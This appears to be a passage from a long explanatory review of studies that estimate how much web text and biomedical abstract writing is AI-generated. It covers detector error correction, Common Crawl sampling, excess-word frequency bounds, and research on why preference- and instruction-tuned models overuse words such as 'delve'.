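They found no significant change in the number of outbound links, how repetitive the text was, or how similar the writing styles were, although 83% of the US adults they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. They also found no increase in factual errors as the AI share grew, but this test could easily have missed a moderate rise. Fifty annotators each checked claims from five pages, so the test covered at most 250 pages over the whole period, or fewer than eight a month.

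Even the highest of these shares is far below the forecast, often credited to Europol, that 90% of online content would be AI-generated by 2026. Europol's *Facing reality?*, a 2022 report on deepfakes, predated ChatGPT. The sentence that Harrison quotes in *Experts* attributes the figure to unnamed experts and covers all kinds of synthetic media.

### Everything in a snapshot

Pew Research Center measured how much AI text appears across the English-language web, including old pages. Its researchers randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2021 to July 2026. They ran open Pangram on the text and counted every page that scored at least 0.2 out of 1. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that threshold.

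Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the figure was 35%. Pew notes that this matches the result of Dolezal and colleagues, but the agreement is weaker than it looks because only 10% to 15% of pages state a publication date in their code, and they are not a random subset. News items and blog posts usually carry a date, but pages such as a plumber's list of services often don't.

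Pew also counted stylistic habits, which doesn't require a detector. On pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in the early 2023 snapshots to 11.2 in the 2026 snapshots. Contrasts such as "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Estimating the share of AI-generated text from these counts would require knowing how often people and models use each habit, but the counts support the upward trend.

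In the largest study, Visokay and colleagues scored 5.1 million pages in every language from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. A random sample would have contained few pages from the best-known websites, so they first sorted domains into six tiers by PageRank, which gives a domain a high score if many other high-scoring domains link to it. The top tier is the highest-scoring 0.001% of domains, about 900, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. The lowest tier, called the tail, is the bottom 90% and includes the sites of dog walkers, hair salons and roofing contractors. From each snapshot the researchers took every domain in the top tier and a random selection from the other five, about 20,000 domains in the plan, and then drew random pages from each domain.

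To get from flags to a share, they divided the pages into about 400 cells. A cell holds the pages that have the same language group, length, PageRank tier and type of domain (.com, .gov and so on). Within each cell and snapshot, the share equation links the flags to the share of AI text, θ, with *h* taken from old pages and *m* from test collections. Many cells contain too few pages for a reliable estimate, so the model assumes that θ has a common structure:

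logit(θ) = μ + tier + domain + length + language + trend over time

Here logit(θ) = ln(θ / (1 − θ)), μ is a baseline, and each of the other terms raises or lowers the share for pages with a particular attribute. The estimate for a cell with few pages can therefore also use data from similar cells. The trend is a smooth curve whose growth rate varies by language, tier and type of domain. The model is Bayesian, so it starts from a stated range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow that range.

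Finally, the researchers weighted each cell by its number of pages in the snapshot, which undoes the over-sampling of famous sites. The same arithmetic works for whole language groups. In August 2026, 35.9% of eligible pages were only in English, 37.3% had no English, 25.0% were bilingual and 1.7% were of unknown language. With estimated AI shares of 32.8%, 17.0%, 20.2% and 27.8%, the overall share is

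0.359 × 32.8 + 0.373 × 17.0 + 0.250 × 20.2 + 0.017 × 27.8 ≈ 23.6%

Visokay and colleagues give a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. They find that growth has sped up from 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. The researchers refitted the model under 16 other sets of assumptions. As long as the model included a time trend and let the detectors' error rates shift after 2021, the August 2026 share stayed between 22.3% and 24.2%. With error rates fixed at their original values, it was 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse. The estimate changed most in a pilot run on a smaller sample, where the false-positive rate could drift a little with every snapshot instead of shifting once. It fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift the researchers allowed, and they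 could not determine from the data which version was better. The 24% figure therefore depends on the assumption that the false-positive rate changed only once.

### Which pages contain the most AI text

Differences between groups are more reliable than the overall level. The second column of figures below gives Visokay and colleagues' estimate for each group if all groups in a comparison had the same mix of the other attributes.

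| Pages, August 2026 | Estimated AI share | With the same mix |
|---|---|---|
| Top PageRank tier | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| Lowest PageRank tier | 27.5% | 26.7% |
| English only | 32.8% | 32.5% |
| Bilingual | 20.2% | 21.4% |
| No English | 17.0% | 16.8% |
| .com | 29.5% | 26.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 7.5% |

The share of AI text rises steadily from the most central tier to the least central one, under every set of assumptions that allows for a shift in error rates and a time trend. The two lowest tiers account for 78.8% of the growth since December 2021, only somewhat more than their 70.5% share of the pages. AI text has spread across the whole web, though more slowly on its best-connected sites.

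A relatively large share of .com and .org pages are in English, where AI text is more common, and adjusting for language alone lowers their AI shares by 2.6 and 2.1 points. Adjusting for all the attributes together narrows the gap between .com and .gov from 23.6 to 18.9 points. The adjusted figures for .gov and .edu are less certain than the rest because most of the combinations in the common mix, such as a long German page on an obscure .gov domain, don't occur there, and the model has to predict them. Pew's 2026 samples showed the same ordering at lower levels, with signs of AI on 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages.

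The estimated AI share is higher for English-only pages than for pages without English, but the size of the gap is uncertain. The estimate for English-only pages is 32% to 34% under nearly all assumptions, while the estimate for pages without English ranges from 13% to 18% because the detector's sensitivity outside English is poorly known. The AI share of bilingual pages overtook that of pages without English between August 2025 and April 2026, depending on the assumptions.

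The estimated AI share is also higher for longer pages, at 30.2% for those of 300 words or more and 15.2% for those under 150 words. The model assumes that the detectors catch AI text equally well at every length. If they miss more of it on short pages, the true difference is smaller.

### Websites made mostly of machine text

The same share of AI-generated pages could come from many sites that use some AI text or from fewer sites that use almost nothing else. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) addressed this by classifying whole websites. It looked for sites whose informational prose is mostly machine-generated with little human input, and tried to exclude sites where people wrote the text and a model polished it.

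Binoculars, the detector He and Govindan used, makes too many errors on single pages to be useful here, so they reduced the errors by combining pages from each site. They removed menus and repeated text, kept 15 pages of prose per site, and calculated nine points along the distribution of the 15 Binoculars scores. A simple classifier then used those nine numbers to label the site as human-written or machine-written. In tests, it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. With a single page per site, it would have missed 15%.

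He and Govindan applied this to 117,069 English-language sites from Common Crawl and found that 7.3% were dominated by machine text. The share was 2.0% among sites that first appeared in the second half of 2022 and 25.0% among those from the first half of 2025. Their headline figure, 20.9% for January to July 2026, appears to come from the same series. If so, it is the share among 2,839 newly appearing sites, not among all websites.

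The drop from 25.0% to 20.9% probably reflects a failing detector. In September 2026 He and Govindan generated 67 sites with the current version of Wix, a commercial website builder, and their method recognised none of them. It also missed every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other recent models. Pangram's commercial detector identified all 67 Wix sites, but classifying 100,000 sites with it would have cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. The published shares are therefore lower bounds, and the recent ones may be far too low.

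Money seems to explain much of the growth. About 80% of the machine-written sites had a clear financial purpose, such as advertising or selling a service, compared with 60% of the others. Advertising income from 18 sites on subjects such as recipes and home life went to a single account. The sites had published more than 290,000 posts, all under invented names. This network would contribute at most 18 pages to a sample that takes one page per website, but in a random sample of pages it could carry as much weight as several thousand ordinary small sites.

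He and Govindan also searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. For 43.8% of the questions, at least one of the top ten results led to a machine-written site. The median position of such sites was 12, against 11 for the others. Graphite suspects that the plateau in new articles occurred because AI articles do badly in search, so publishers stopped expanding their use of AI. It cites its own study of Google and ChatGPT, but on Bing the machine-written sites ranked only slightly lower.

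### How a flat share of new text fits a rising share of all text

| Study | Text counted | Detector | Latest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles | Average of three commercial detectors | 50%, early 2026 |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English pages, one per site | Pangram 3 | 35%, mid-2025 |
| Pew Research Center | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Open Pangram | 35%, July 2026 |
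| Pew Research Center | All English pages | Open Pangram | 10%, July 2026 |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with 500 or more characters of main text | Open Pangram and Binoculars, corrected for errors | 24%, August 2026 |

The AI share of new articles has been flat since early 2025, while the AI share of all pages has grown faster than before. Both can happen at once because newer pages make up more of a snapshot over time. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 pages in a snapshot are AI-generated, and each year 200 random pages are replaced by 200 new ones, half of them AI-generated. In the first year the snapshot loses 20 AI-generated pages and gains 100, for a total of 180. The total reaches 244 after two years and about 295 after three. The AI share of all pages therefore rises from 10% to nearly 30%, even though the AI share of new pages stays at 50%.

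In general, the yearly change in the share of all text is

change = turnover × (share of new text − share of all text)

where turnover is the fraction of pages replaced each year. This also shows how far the explanation reaches. According to Visokay and colleagues, AI text averaged about 6.5% of all pages between February 2023 and January 2025, and about 17% since. If the share of new text averaged 35% in the earlier period, roughly in line with Graphite's curve, and 50% in the later one, the difference in brackets grew from about 28 to 33 points. At constant turnover, growth should have sped up by some 15%. The estimates show an increase of about 75%.

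So a flat share of new articles can explain why the total keeps rising, but it can't explain most of the acceleration. Turnover may have increased, since AI makes it easier to publish more. Among pre-ChatGPT sites in Bing's results, He and Govindan found that the Internet Archive saved 2.3 times as many new pages from the typical machine-written site after ChatGPT's release as before, and 0.7 times as many from the typical other site. Owners also replace old text. Of 34,172 Common Crawl sites with pages from both before and after the release, 14% showed a clear move towards machine-like scores, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The AI share of other kinds of pages, such as product descriptions and company profiles, may still be rising towards that of articles. Some of the acceleration may also come from a rising false-positive rate, because the model of Visokay and colleagues would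 count the extra false positives as AI text.

### Why two estimates from one archive differ

The widest gap is between 10% of English pages in Pew's July 2026 sample and 32.8% of English-only pages a month later in the estimate of Visokay and colleagues. The obvious suspect is the correction for errors, since Pew made none. With a false-positive rate of 1%, as on Pew's pages from before ChatGPT, and the 72% sensitivity that open Pangram shows on the RAID test collection, Pew's figure becomes

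(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.72 − 0.01) ≈ 0.13

or 13%. To reach 32.8%, the detector would have to catch only 28% of AI pages.

The correction also changes the estimate in the other study less than one might expect. In the model fitted by Visokay and colleagues, open Pangram's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate is 0.97 before 2022 for some kinds of English pages. Its sensitivity on those pages must then have been at least 97%, and the estimated shift after 2021 lowers this to about 93%. Under this model, the detector misses few AI pages on the English web, so the raw rate of flags on English-only pages must also have been about a third. The two teams ran the same program, but one got about three times as many flags as the other.

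The threshold can explain some of this difference. On pages from before ChatGPT, the set-up used by Visokay and colleagues flagged 4.5%, while Pew's flagged about 1%. But the correction removes most of the extra false flags. A different threshold would matter only if many AI pages scored just below Pew's threshold of 0.2. Pew chose that value to match the totals from Pangram's commercial detector, so the commercial detector would also have to have missed a large group of AI pages.

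Minimum page length explains more of the difference. Visokay and colleagues set a 500-character minimum, which left 58% of page captures, while Pew reports no minimum. If none of the excluded pages contained AI text, and if the 58% applies to English pages, the 32.8% AI share among eligible pages would equal 19% of all pages. Assuming no AI text in the excluded pages is extreme, but shorter pages do have a lower AI share among the pages that remain. Pew may also have counted bilingual pages as English. Combining the English-only and bilingual groups lowers the 32.8% to 27.6% and the 19% to 16%.

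Weighting contributes little to the difference between the two estimates. Visokay and colleagues over-sampled central sites but weighted their results back to the full snapshot, and a simple random sample like Pew's needs no weights to represent it. The extra month adds less than one point.

These steps bring the two studies' estimates to about 16% and 13%, but only if short pages contain no AI text. Visokay and colleagues make a similar comparison, calculating that open Pangram would flag 13% to 19% of all English captures without text extraction. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. The difference of three to nine percentage points remains unexplained.

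Text extraction is a likely cause of the remainder. Pew used Common Crawl's own text files, which remove a page's code but keep its menus, lists of links and footers. Visokay and colleagues used a program that tries to isolate the main text. If a page contains 300 words of AI prose and 500 words of navigation, the detector may give the mixture a low score, which would make Pew's figure too low. The most direct test would be to run the detector on the text that both extraction methods produce from the same recent pages.

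The other possibility is that the higher figure still contains false flags. Visokay and colleagues' model puts the AI share in 2019 at 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on the tier, although the web had almost no AI text then. They used Pangram 4 to confirm that flags on old pages were errors, but did not run it on recent pages. Binoculars offers only a weak check. In the latest snapshots, it also flagged 8% to 13% of the pages that open Pangram flagged. That is more than the roughly 3% expected if all of open Pangram's flags were false, based on Binoculars' false-positive rate on English-only pages, so at least some of the flags are correct. It is also far less than the 34% to 73% of AI texts that Binoculars caught in tests. He and Govindan's tests suggest a reason, since Binoculars missed almost all text from the newest models. The low overlap could therefore come from recent AI text that Binoculars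 misses or from many mistakes by open Pangram.

The ages of pages give another way to check the overall share. The same correction as before raises Pew's 35% for pages dated after ChatGPT's release to 48%. If that rate also holds for undated pages from the same period, and older pages contain no AI text, an overall share of 13% means about a quarter of English pages are newer than ChatGPT, and a share of 32.8% means about two thirds are. Two thirds seems high for a snapshot of everything online, though less so for longer pages alone, and owners who rewrite old pages with AI would raise the share without adding new pages. A reliable count of page ages would narrow the range considerably, but at least 85% of pages carry no date.

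## Excess words in biomedical abstracts

Scientific abstracts have publication dates, which most web pages lack, so researchers can track how the wording of a whole field changes from year to year. Kobak and colleagues used these dates to estimate the minimum share of PubMed abstracts edited with AI, without using a detector or a sample of AI text.

Kobak and colleagues took their method from studies of excess mortality. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists compared the number of deaths in a country with the number they expected from earlier years, and treated the difference as the toll of the pandemic. They could do this without knowing what each person had died of. Kobak and colleagues likewise compare the number of abstracts that contain a word with the number they would expect from earlier years, without judging any single abstract. A weakness of both methods is that the excess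 also includes the effects of anything else that changed in the same period.

### The expected frequency of a word

Kobak and colleagues first had to clean their 15.1 million abstracts. Publishers sometimes attach a copyright line or citation instructions to an abstract, and if a journal started doing so in 2023, the words in that text would falsely appear as excess words. They therefore wrote more than 100 search patterns to remove such text, and this changed 286,744 abstracts.

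For each year, the study counted how many abstracts contained each word at least once. It counted different forms of a word, such as "delve" and "delves", separately. The main analysis covers the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024.

The expected frequency for 2024 comes from a straight line through 2021 and 2022. Kobak and colleagues left out 2023 because language models could already have affected it. In the notation of the share equation, where *r* is the observed frequency and *h* the frequency in human text,

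h(2024) = r(2022) + 2 × max(r(2022) − r(2021), 0)

If a word appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 2.3% in 2022, its expected frequency in 2024 is 2.3 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.9%. If it had instead fallen from 2.3% to 2.0%, its expected frequency would stay at 2.0%, because the formula does not project declines forward. This makes the expected frequency higher and the excess smaller, so the estimate of the excess is conservative.

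Kobak and colleagues then compare the two frequencies using the frequency gap, r − h, and the frequency ratio, r / h. A word that goes from 0.1% of abstracts to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 percentage points. A word that goes from 50% to 60% has a ratio of 1.2 but a gap of 10 points. The ratio is therefore useful for finding rare words that have suddenly become fashionable. The gap is useful for finding common words that have spread to many more abstracts, and it is the only one of the two that gives a bound on the AI share.

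### What changed in 2024

"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts in 2024 as expected from the trend, "underscores" in 13.8 times as many and "showcasing" in 10.7 times as many. Plainer words had the largest gaps in percentage points. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points above its trend, compared with 4.1 for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial".

Scientific vocabulary changes every year, so Kobak and colleagues ran the same calculation for each year from 2013 to 2023. Epidemics produced high ratios, such as 9.9 for "ebola" in 2015 and 40.4 for "zika" in 2017. But no word had a gap above one point in any year from 2013 to 2019. Covid was the first event to produce larger gaps, of up to six points, and its new vocabulary had ratios above 1,000.

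To compare whole years, they classed a word as excess if its gap was above one percentage point or its ratio was above a cut-off, which is higher for rarer words. They set these limits so that most words in the years before Covid fell well below them. The number of excess words reached 190 in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. Counting forms of the same word together, such as "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving", lowers these totals to 180 and 343.

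The type of excess word also changed. Kobak and colleagues sorted all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 into content words, such as "masks", and style words, such as "intricate". They labelled the words from an alphabetical list that did not show the year, so they could not favour one answer for 2024. The Covid words were almost all content words, and most content words were nouns. In 2024, 379 of the 454 excess words were style words, and 66% of those style words were verbs and 14% were adjectives. A new disease or technique gives researchers new things to name, but no reason to write "showcasing" more often. One abstract from 2023 contains the phrase "a comprehensive grasp of the intricate interplay", which would fit almost any topic in biology.

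### The lower bound from one word

The frequency gap is a lower bound on the AI share, *a*, as a rearrangement of the share equation shows:

r − h = a(m − h)

The gap between the share of abstracts that contain a word and the share expected from its earlier trend can't exceed the share of abstracts edited with AI, because each edited abstract adds at most one to the count of abstracts containing the word. For "potential", the gap in 2024 was 5.2 percentage points. If human use of the word stayed on its trend, a model must have processed at least 5.2% of that year's abstracts.

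The true share of AI-edited abstracts could be much higher than the 5.2-point gap. The two would be equal only if every AI-edited abstract contained "potential" and no human abstract did. If 30% of abstracts were AI-edited, the gap would mean that editing with a model raised the chance of an abstract containing the word by about 17 points (0.052 / 0.30), which is believable for a single word.

### Why a set of words gives a higher bound

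An AI-edited abstract without "potential" may still contain "crucial" or "delves". Kobak and colleagues therefore also counted abstracts with at least one word from a chosen set. The set acts as a single sign in the share equation, with its own *r*, *h* and *m*, and gives a lower bound in the same way.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 abstracts are AI-edited. Each of two marker words appears in 90 of the AI-edited abstracts, and 30 of these contain both words, so 150 contain at least one. Each word also appears in 35 of the 700 human-written abstracts, and none of these contain both, so 70 contain at least one.

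| Sign | Observed | Expected without AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 12.5% | 5% | 7.5 points |
| Second word | 12.5% | 5% | 7.5 points |
| At least one of the two | 22% | 10% | 12 points |

The pair gives a higher bound than either word alone, but is still below the true share of 30%. Adding the two single-word gaps would give 15 points, because the 30 AI-edited abstracts with both words would count twice. With ten such words, the sum would be 75 points, above the true share. Counting each abstract once avoids this error however much the words overlap, so Kobak and colleagues didn't have to assume that the words occur independently.

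However, a larger set does not always give a higher bound. As the set grows, more human abstracts contain one of its words by chance. If 80% of human abstracts do, the gap *m* − *h* can be at most a fifth of the true share. The best set therefore contains words that are common in AI text, but few human abstracts contain any of them.

Searching every combination of 379 style words was impractical, so Kobak and colleagues used two shortcuts. For the rare set, they tried various frequency cut-offs, each time taking all the excess style words below the cut-off. The gap was largest, at 13.6 percentage points, with words that appeared in fewer than 2% of abstracts. That set has 291 words, including "meticulously" and "underexplored" but also ordinary ones such as "typically" and "involves".

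For the common set, they started with the words that had the largest individual gaps and adjusted the selection by hand to maximise the combined gap. The final ten words were "across", "additionally", "comprehensive", "crucial", "enhancing", "exhibited", "insights", "notably", "particularly" and "within", with a combined gap of 13.4 points.

The published figure of 13.5% is the average of the two lower bounds. It is slightly cautious, because if both bounds are valid, the share is at least 13.6%. A share of 13.5% amounts to at least 200,000 papers a year. Kobak and colleagues also calculated a gap of 6.9 points for "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" in 2021. By this measure, AI-edited abstracts in 2024 were at least 1.9 times as common as abstracts about Covid at their peak.

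### How far to trust the 13.5%

Kobak and colleagues describe the two sets as independent estimates and their agreement as a sign of robustness. The sets share no words, so the result doesn't depend on "delves" or any other single word. But both estimates use the same abstracts and the same two baseline years. If people's own style had departed from its trend after 2022 for some other reason, both gaps would have grown.

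Many of the marker words were becoming more popular before ChatGPT. *Delving Into PubMed Records* (Matsui, 2025) took 135 words and phrases that 15 earlier studies had linked to language models, and compared their use in PubMed since 2000 with that of 84 routine phrases such as "control group". The routine phrases stayed roughly level on average. The AI-linked terms started to climb in 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT could have affected published papers, and climbed faster in 2023 and 2024.

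The straight line accounts for steady growth but not for growth that was speeding up by itself, because it only carries the rise from 2021 to 2022 forward. It is also sensitive to an unusual value in either baseline year, because there are only two. If the word in the first example had appeared in 2.1% of abstracts in 2021 instead of 2.0%, its expected frequency in 2024 would have been 2.7% instead of 2.9%.

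Applying the method to years when nobody was using a chatbot to write shows how large such errors can be. In Kobak and colleagues' results for 2013 to 2019, natural drift moves single words by less than a point. Small drifts can add up across a set of words, and *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* provides the best check of this. It chose the words using half of the journals and measured the gap on the other half, which keeps the search for a large gap from inflating the result. In years before ChatGPT, it found false gaps of −0.8 to 2.9 points. Korean abstracts may drift more or less than English ones, and the Korean collection is much smaller, but an error of that size would still leave a bound of more than 10% for PubMed.

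Some of the excess could come from people who picked up the new words without using a model, but that effect was probably small in 2024, barely two years after ChatGPT's release. The 13.5% is therefore a sound minimum, but it is little help in estimating how much higher the true share was.

### Fields, countries and journals

Kobak and colleagues applied the same two sets of words to parts of PubMed, such as papers from one country or in one field. They identified the country from the first author's first affiliation and the field from the journal's name.

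| Abstracts from 2024 | Frequency gap |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, Australia | about 5% |
| China, South Korea, Taiwan | about 20% |
| Computation, bioinformatics | about 20% |
| *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* | 7% |
| Specialised Nature journals | 10% |
| Frontiers journals | 20% |
| MDPI journals | 21% |
| *Sensors* (an MDPI journal) | 25% |
| South Korean papers in *Sensors* | 34% |
| Computation papers from China | 41% |

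Men and women barely differed, at 11% and 10%, although the researchers could infer gender from first names for only 55% of authors. Kobak and colleagues found the largest gap, around 50%, in a cluster of about 400 papers on recognising objects in images with neural networks. They identified the cluster on a map that places abstracts with similar content close together. Most papers in the cluster came from China, and more than half appeared in *Sensors*.

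The obvious explanation is that some groups use language models more than others. Computer scientists knew about the tools early. Authors who write in a second language gain more from help with their English. Journals with quick or simplified reviewing may attract authors who want to put little effort into a paper.

But the gap equals a(m − h), so two groups with the same AI share can have very different gaps. Suppose that 40% of authors in both China and the UK used a model in 2024. Then *m* − *h* would be 0.5 for China, where the gap is 20%, and 0.125 for the UK, where the gap is 5%. Kobak and colleagues suggest that this could happen because native speakers may be better at noticing words like "delves" in a model's draft, and may delete them. Their use of a model would then barely affect the word counts.

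The human rate can also differ between groups. Holzwarth and colleagues found that before 2023, authors in countries where English is not the main language used the marker words much less than authors in English-speaking countries. If a model brings both groups' prose to a similar style, the group that started lower shows the larger rise, even if both groups use the model equally and delete none of the marker words.

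Publication delays could also explain part of the low figure for *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. A paper that appeared in early 2024 after a year in review was submitted in early 2023, when fewer researchers had tried ChatGPT. Changes in writing habits therefore appear sooner in computing journals and those of publishers with fast reviewing than in a selective journal that takes many months.

Kobak and colleagues argue that the true share for all of biomedicine may be closer to the highest values, above 30%, because the groups with those values use AI most naively, which makes it easiest to detect. This is reasonable if other groups use models about as often but hide it better. If they use models less, the high values apply only to the groups they come from. Word counts alone can't distinguish these cases, so Topaz and Bahl, according to the Korean study, warn against using shifts in vocabulary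 to explain who uses AI. The lower bounds remain valid for each group. At least 41% of computation abstracts from China were processed with a model, if the trend assumption holds there, but it doesn't follow that Chinese authors used AI eight times as often as British ones.

### Do language models really prefer these words?

Kobak and colleagues attribute the excess words to language models because of the timing and because the words concern style, but they did not examine any model's output. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) provides direct evidence. Juzek and Ward started with words that became more frequent in PubMed between 2020 and 2024 and excluded those with an obvious cause, such as "omicron", which left 50 words with unexplained increases.

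They then had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were also significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions than in the originals. These included "delves", which had risen in PubMed from 0.21 to 14.38 uses per million words. Others, such as "mash", had become more popular but were not significantly more common in ChatGPT's versions. Unexplained growth alone is therefore not enough to identify a marker word, but the test confirms that the model overuses the best-known examples.

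It is less obvious why a model would overuse these words, since it learns to write by predicting human text. Juzek and Ward found the 21 words far more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in human-written arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia or a collection made up mostly of news. This suggests that the model did not simply copy the word frequencies in its pretraining data, though the evidence is indirect because those data are secret.

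### Preference tuning

Most research into the cause has focused on preference tuning. After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers, a step called instruction tuning. In preference tuning, they then collect human judgments of the model's answers, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind. If raters slightly favour text with words such as "intricate", perhaps because they read quickly and take elaborate wording as a sign of quality, repeated training could amplify that preference until the model greatly overuses such words.

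Researchers can test part of this by comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with the tuned version from the same company. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave both versions of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and the base version 0.6 times. For the verb "underscore", the rates were 124.9 and 4.3. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and all but one of them were also more common in its text than in the second halves that people had written.

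Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison to six families of models and 42,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. From the human, base and tuned continuation of each abstract, they took a passage of 50 words and recorded which words appeared in it. Let *H*, *B* and *I* be the fractions of human, base and tuned passages that contain a given word. Their measure of the change due to tuning is

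shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

If a word appears in 10% of human passages, 12% of base-model passages and 20% of tuned-model passages, the shift is min(10, 8) − 2 = 6 points. The formula is strict because it subtracts any overuse by the base model, even after comparing the tuned model with the base model.

The results vary by word. Averaged over the six families, tuned models overused "crucial" by 5.3 points compared with people, and 5.2 of those points appeared after pretraining. For "additionally", the overuse was 7.4 points, of which 6.5 appeared after pretraining. Both words belong to Kobak and colleagues' common set. Tuned models also overused "suggest", by 9.3 points, but base models overused it by 9.6 points, so tuning does not explain the overuse of that word.

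Juzek and colleagues also found that tuned models overuse 240 of the 291 words in the rare set. This supports the link between the set and language models, although it would be more convincing alongside the rate for ordinary words of similar frequency. The comparison does not include ChatGPT because OpenAI has not published a base version of its recent models.

### Did human raters cause it?

These comparisons show that much of the overuse arises after pretraining, but not that human ratings caused it, because the tuned versions also went through instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward therefore tried to measure the raters' preference directly.

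In the 2024 paper's first experiment, 201 people in India chose between abstracts with and without the 21 words, shown in pairs. They showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, possibly because they already knew the word as a sign of AI. The design was also flawed because telling ChatGPT to fit "surpasses" into an unrelated abstract tends to make the abstract worse.

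For the 2025 study, Juzek and Ward had the tuned Llama model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They removed versions containing the 21 best-known AI words and selected 30 pairs of versions similar in length. In each pair, one version had many of the words that tuning had made more common, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where AI companies often hire raters, and 90% of the participants were from Africa. Nearly half failed the checks for attention, speed or completeness, and their ratings were excluded. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, people chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

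The evidence for this preference is weaker than the "highly significant" result Juzek and Ward report. Their main test treats every rating as independent, although each participant could contribute up to 20. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they tested its estimate against 0% when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The model's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts the result only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The preference also reversed in pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", with 46.6% choosing that version.

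Other evidence points to instruction tuning. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked models for one-word answers, including the OLMo models, whose developer publishes a copy after each stage of training. In the largest OLMo model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer across all models rose from 23% to 54% with instruction tuning and changed little with preference tuning. When asked to pick a word, the base model never chose "serendipity", a common choice among chatbots. The word appeared after instruction tuning and became less frequent in later stages. Picking a single word is a very different task from writing an abstract, and part of the change came from the base model learning to answer questions at all. But researchers could use the same copies to repeat the abstract experiment stage by stage, which would be a much better test than comparing only the first and last versions.

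A popular theory holds that "delve" entered ChatGPT through raters in Africa, because the word is common in Nigerian English. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in an international collection of English texts, but most of its national sections have only about a million words, too few to measure a word that might occur once or twice per million.

Developers repeat this later training for every new model, so the words a model overuses can change from one version to the next. Authors also learn to delete the well-known ones. Matsui cites evidence that researchers have been avoiding "delve" and "intricate" since about March 2024. A word list from 2024 will catch a smaller fraction of later AI text, and its frequency gap could level off or fall even while more authors use a model.

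## From a lower bound to an estimate: full papers, later years and other languages

The 13.5% minimum for 2024 leaves out AI-edited abstracts that contain none of the chosen words, as well as those that would have contained one without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier study, tried to include both groups. They estimate 89% for full biomedical papers from December 2025, by far the highest estimate of its kind. Unlike the frequency gap, their estimate can be too high even when the assumed trend in human wording is right.

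### Counting the texts without the word

In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in their collection, against 33% expected from the 2018–2022 trend. The 17-point gap means that models had edited at least 17% of the abstracts. But a third of the AI-edited abstracts would have contained "these" without any editing, so those abstracts don't add to the gap.

The correction is easier to follow by counting the abstracts without the word. If nobody had used AI, 67% would have lacked "these". Only 50% did, so at least 17 of every 67 such abstracts, or 25%, must have gained the word from a model. This is the tighter of the two lower bounds that follow from the share equation:

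a ≥ (r − h) / (1 − h) = 1 − (1 − r) / (1 − h)

where 1 − r is the observed fraction of texts without the word and 1 − h is the expected fraction.

Strictly, the tighter bound of 25% applies only to abstracts that would have lacked "these" without AI. Extending it to all abstracts requires assuming that authors who would have written "these" themselves use AI as often as other authors. The plain gap does not need this assumption.

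### Why a large set of words gives an estimate

The bound equals the true share if every AI-edited text contains the word, because *m* is then 1. No single word appears in nearly all of these texts, but nearly all of them can contain at least one word from a large set. Holzwarth and colleagues started with the 379 style words that had become more common in PubMed abstracts by 2024 and formed sets of all the words below a frequency cut-off. They tried 19 cut-offs and kept the one with the highest bound for 2025. For abstracts from December 2025, the 200 rarest words give a bound of 11%, while the chosen set gives 68%.

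An invented example shows why size matters so much. Suppose that AI-edited texts contain three times as many of the set's words as human texts do, that the words occur independently of one another, and that the true AI share is 60%.

| | Small set | Large set |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of set words in a human text | 0.5 | 2 |
| Average number in an AI-edited text | 1.5 | 6 |
| Human texts with none | 60.7% | 13.5% |
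| AI-edited texts with none | 22.3% | 0.2% |
| Resulting bound | 38% | 59% |

Human texts usually contain at least one word from the large set, and AI-edited texts almost always do. With this set, the bound comes within about a percentage point of the true share, so Holzwarth and colleagues treat it as an estimate.

A set of words can also be too large. If human texts contained five of the words on average, fewer than 1% would contain none, and a tiny error in the trend could greatly distort the result. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore rejected cut-offs with a standard error above 2.5 percentage points.

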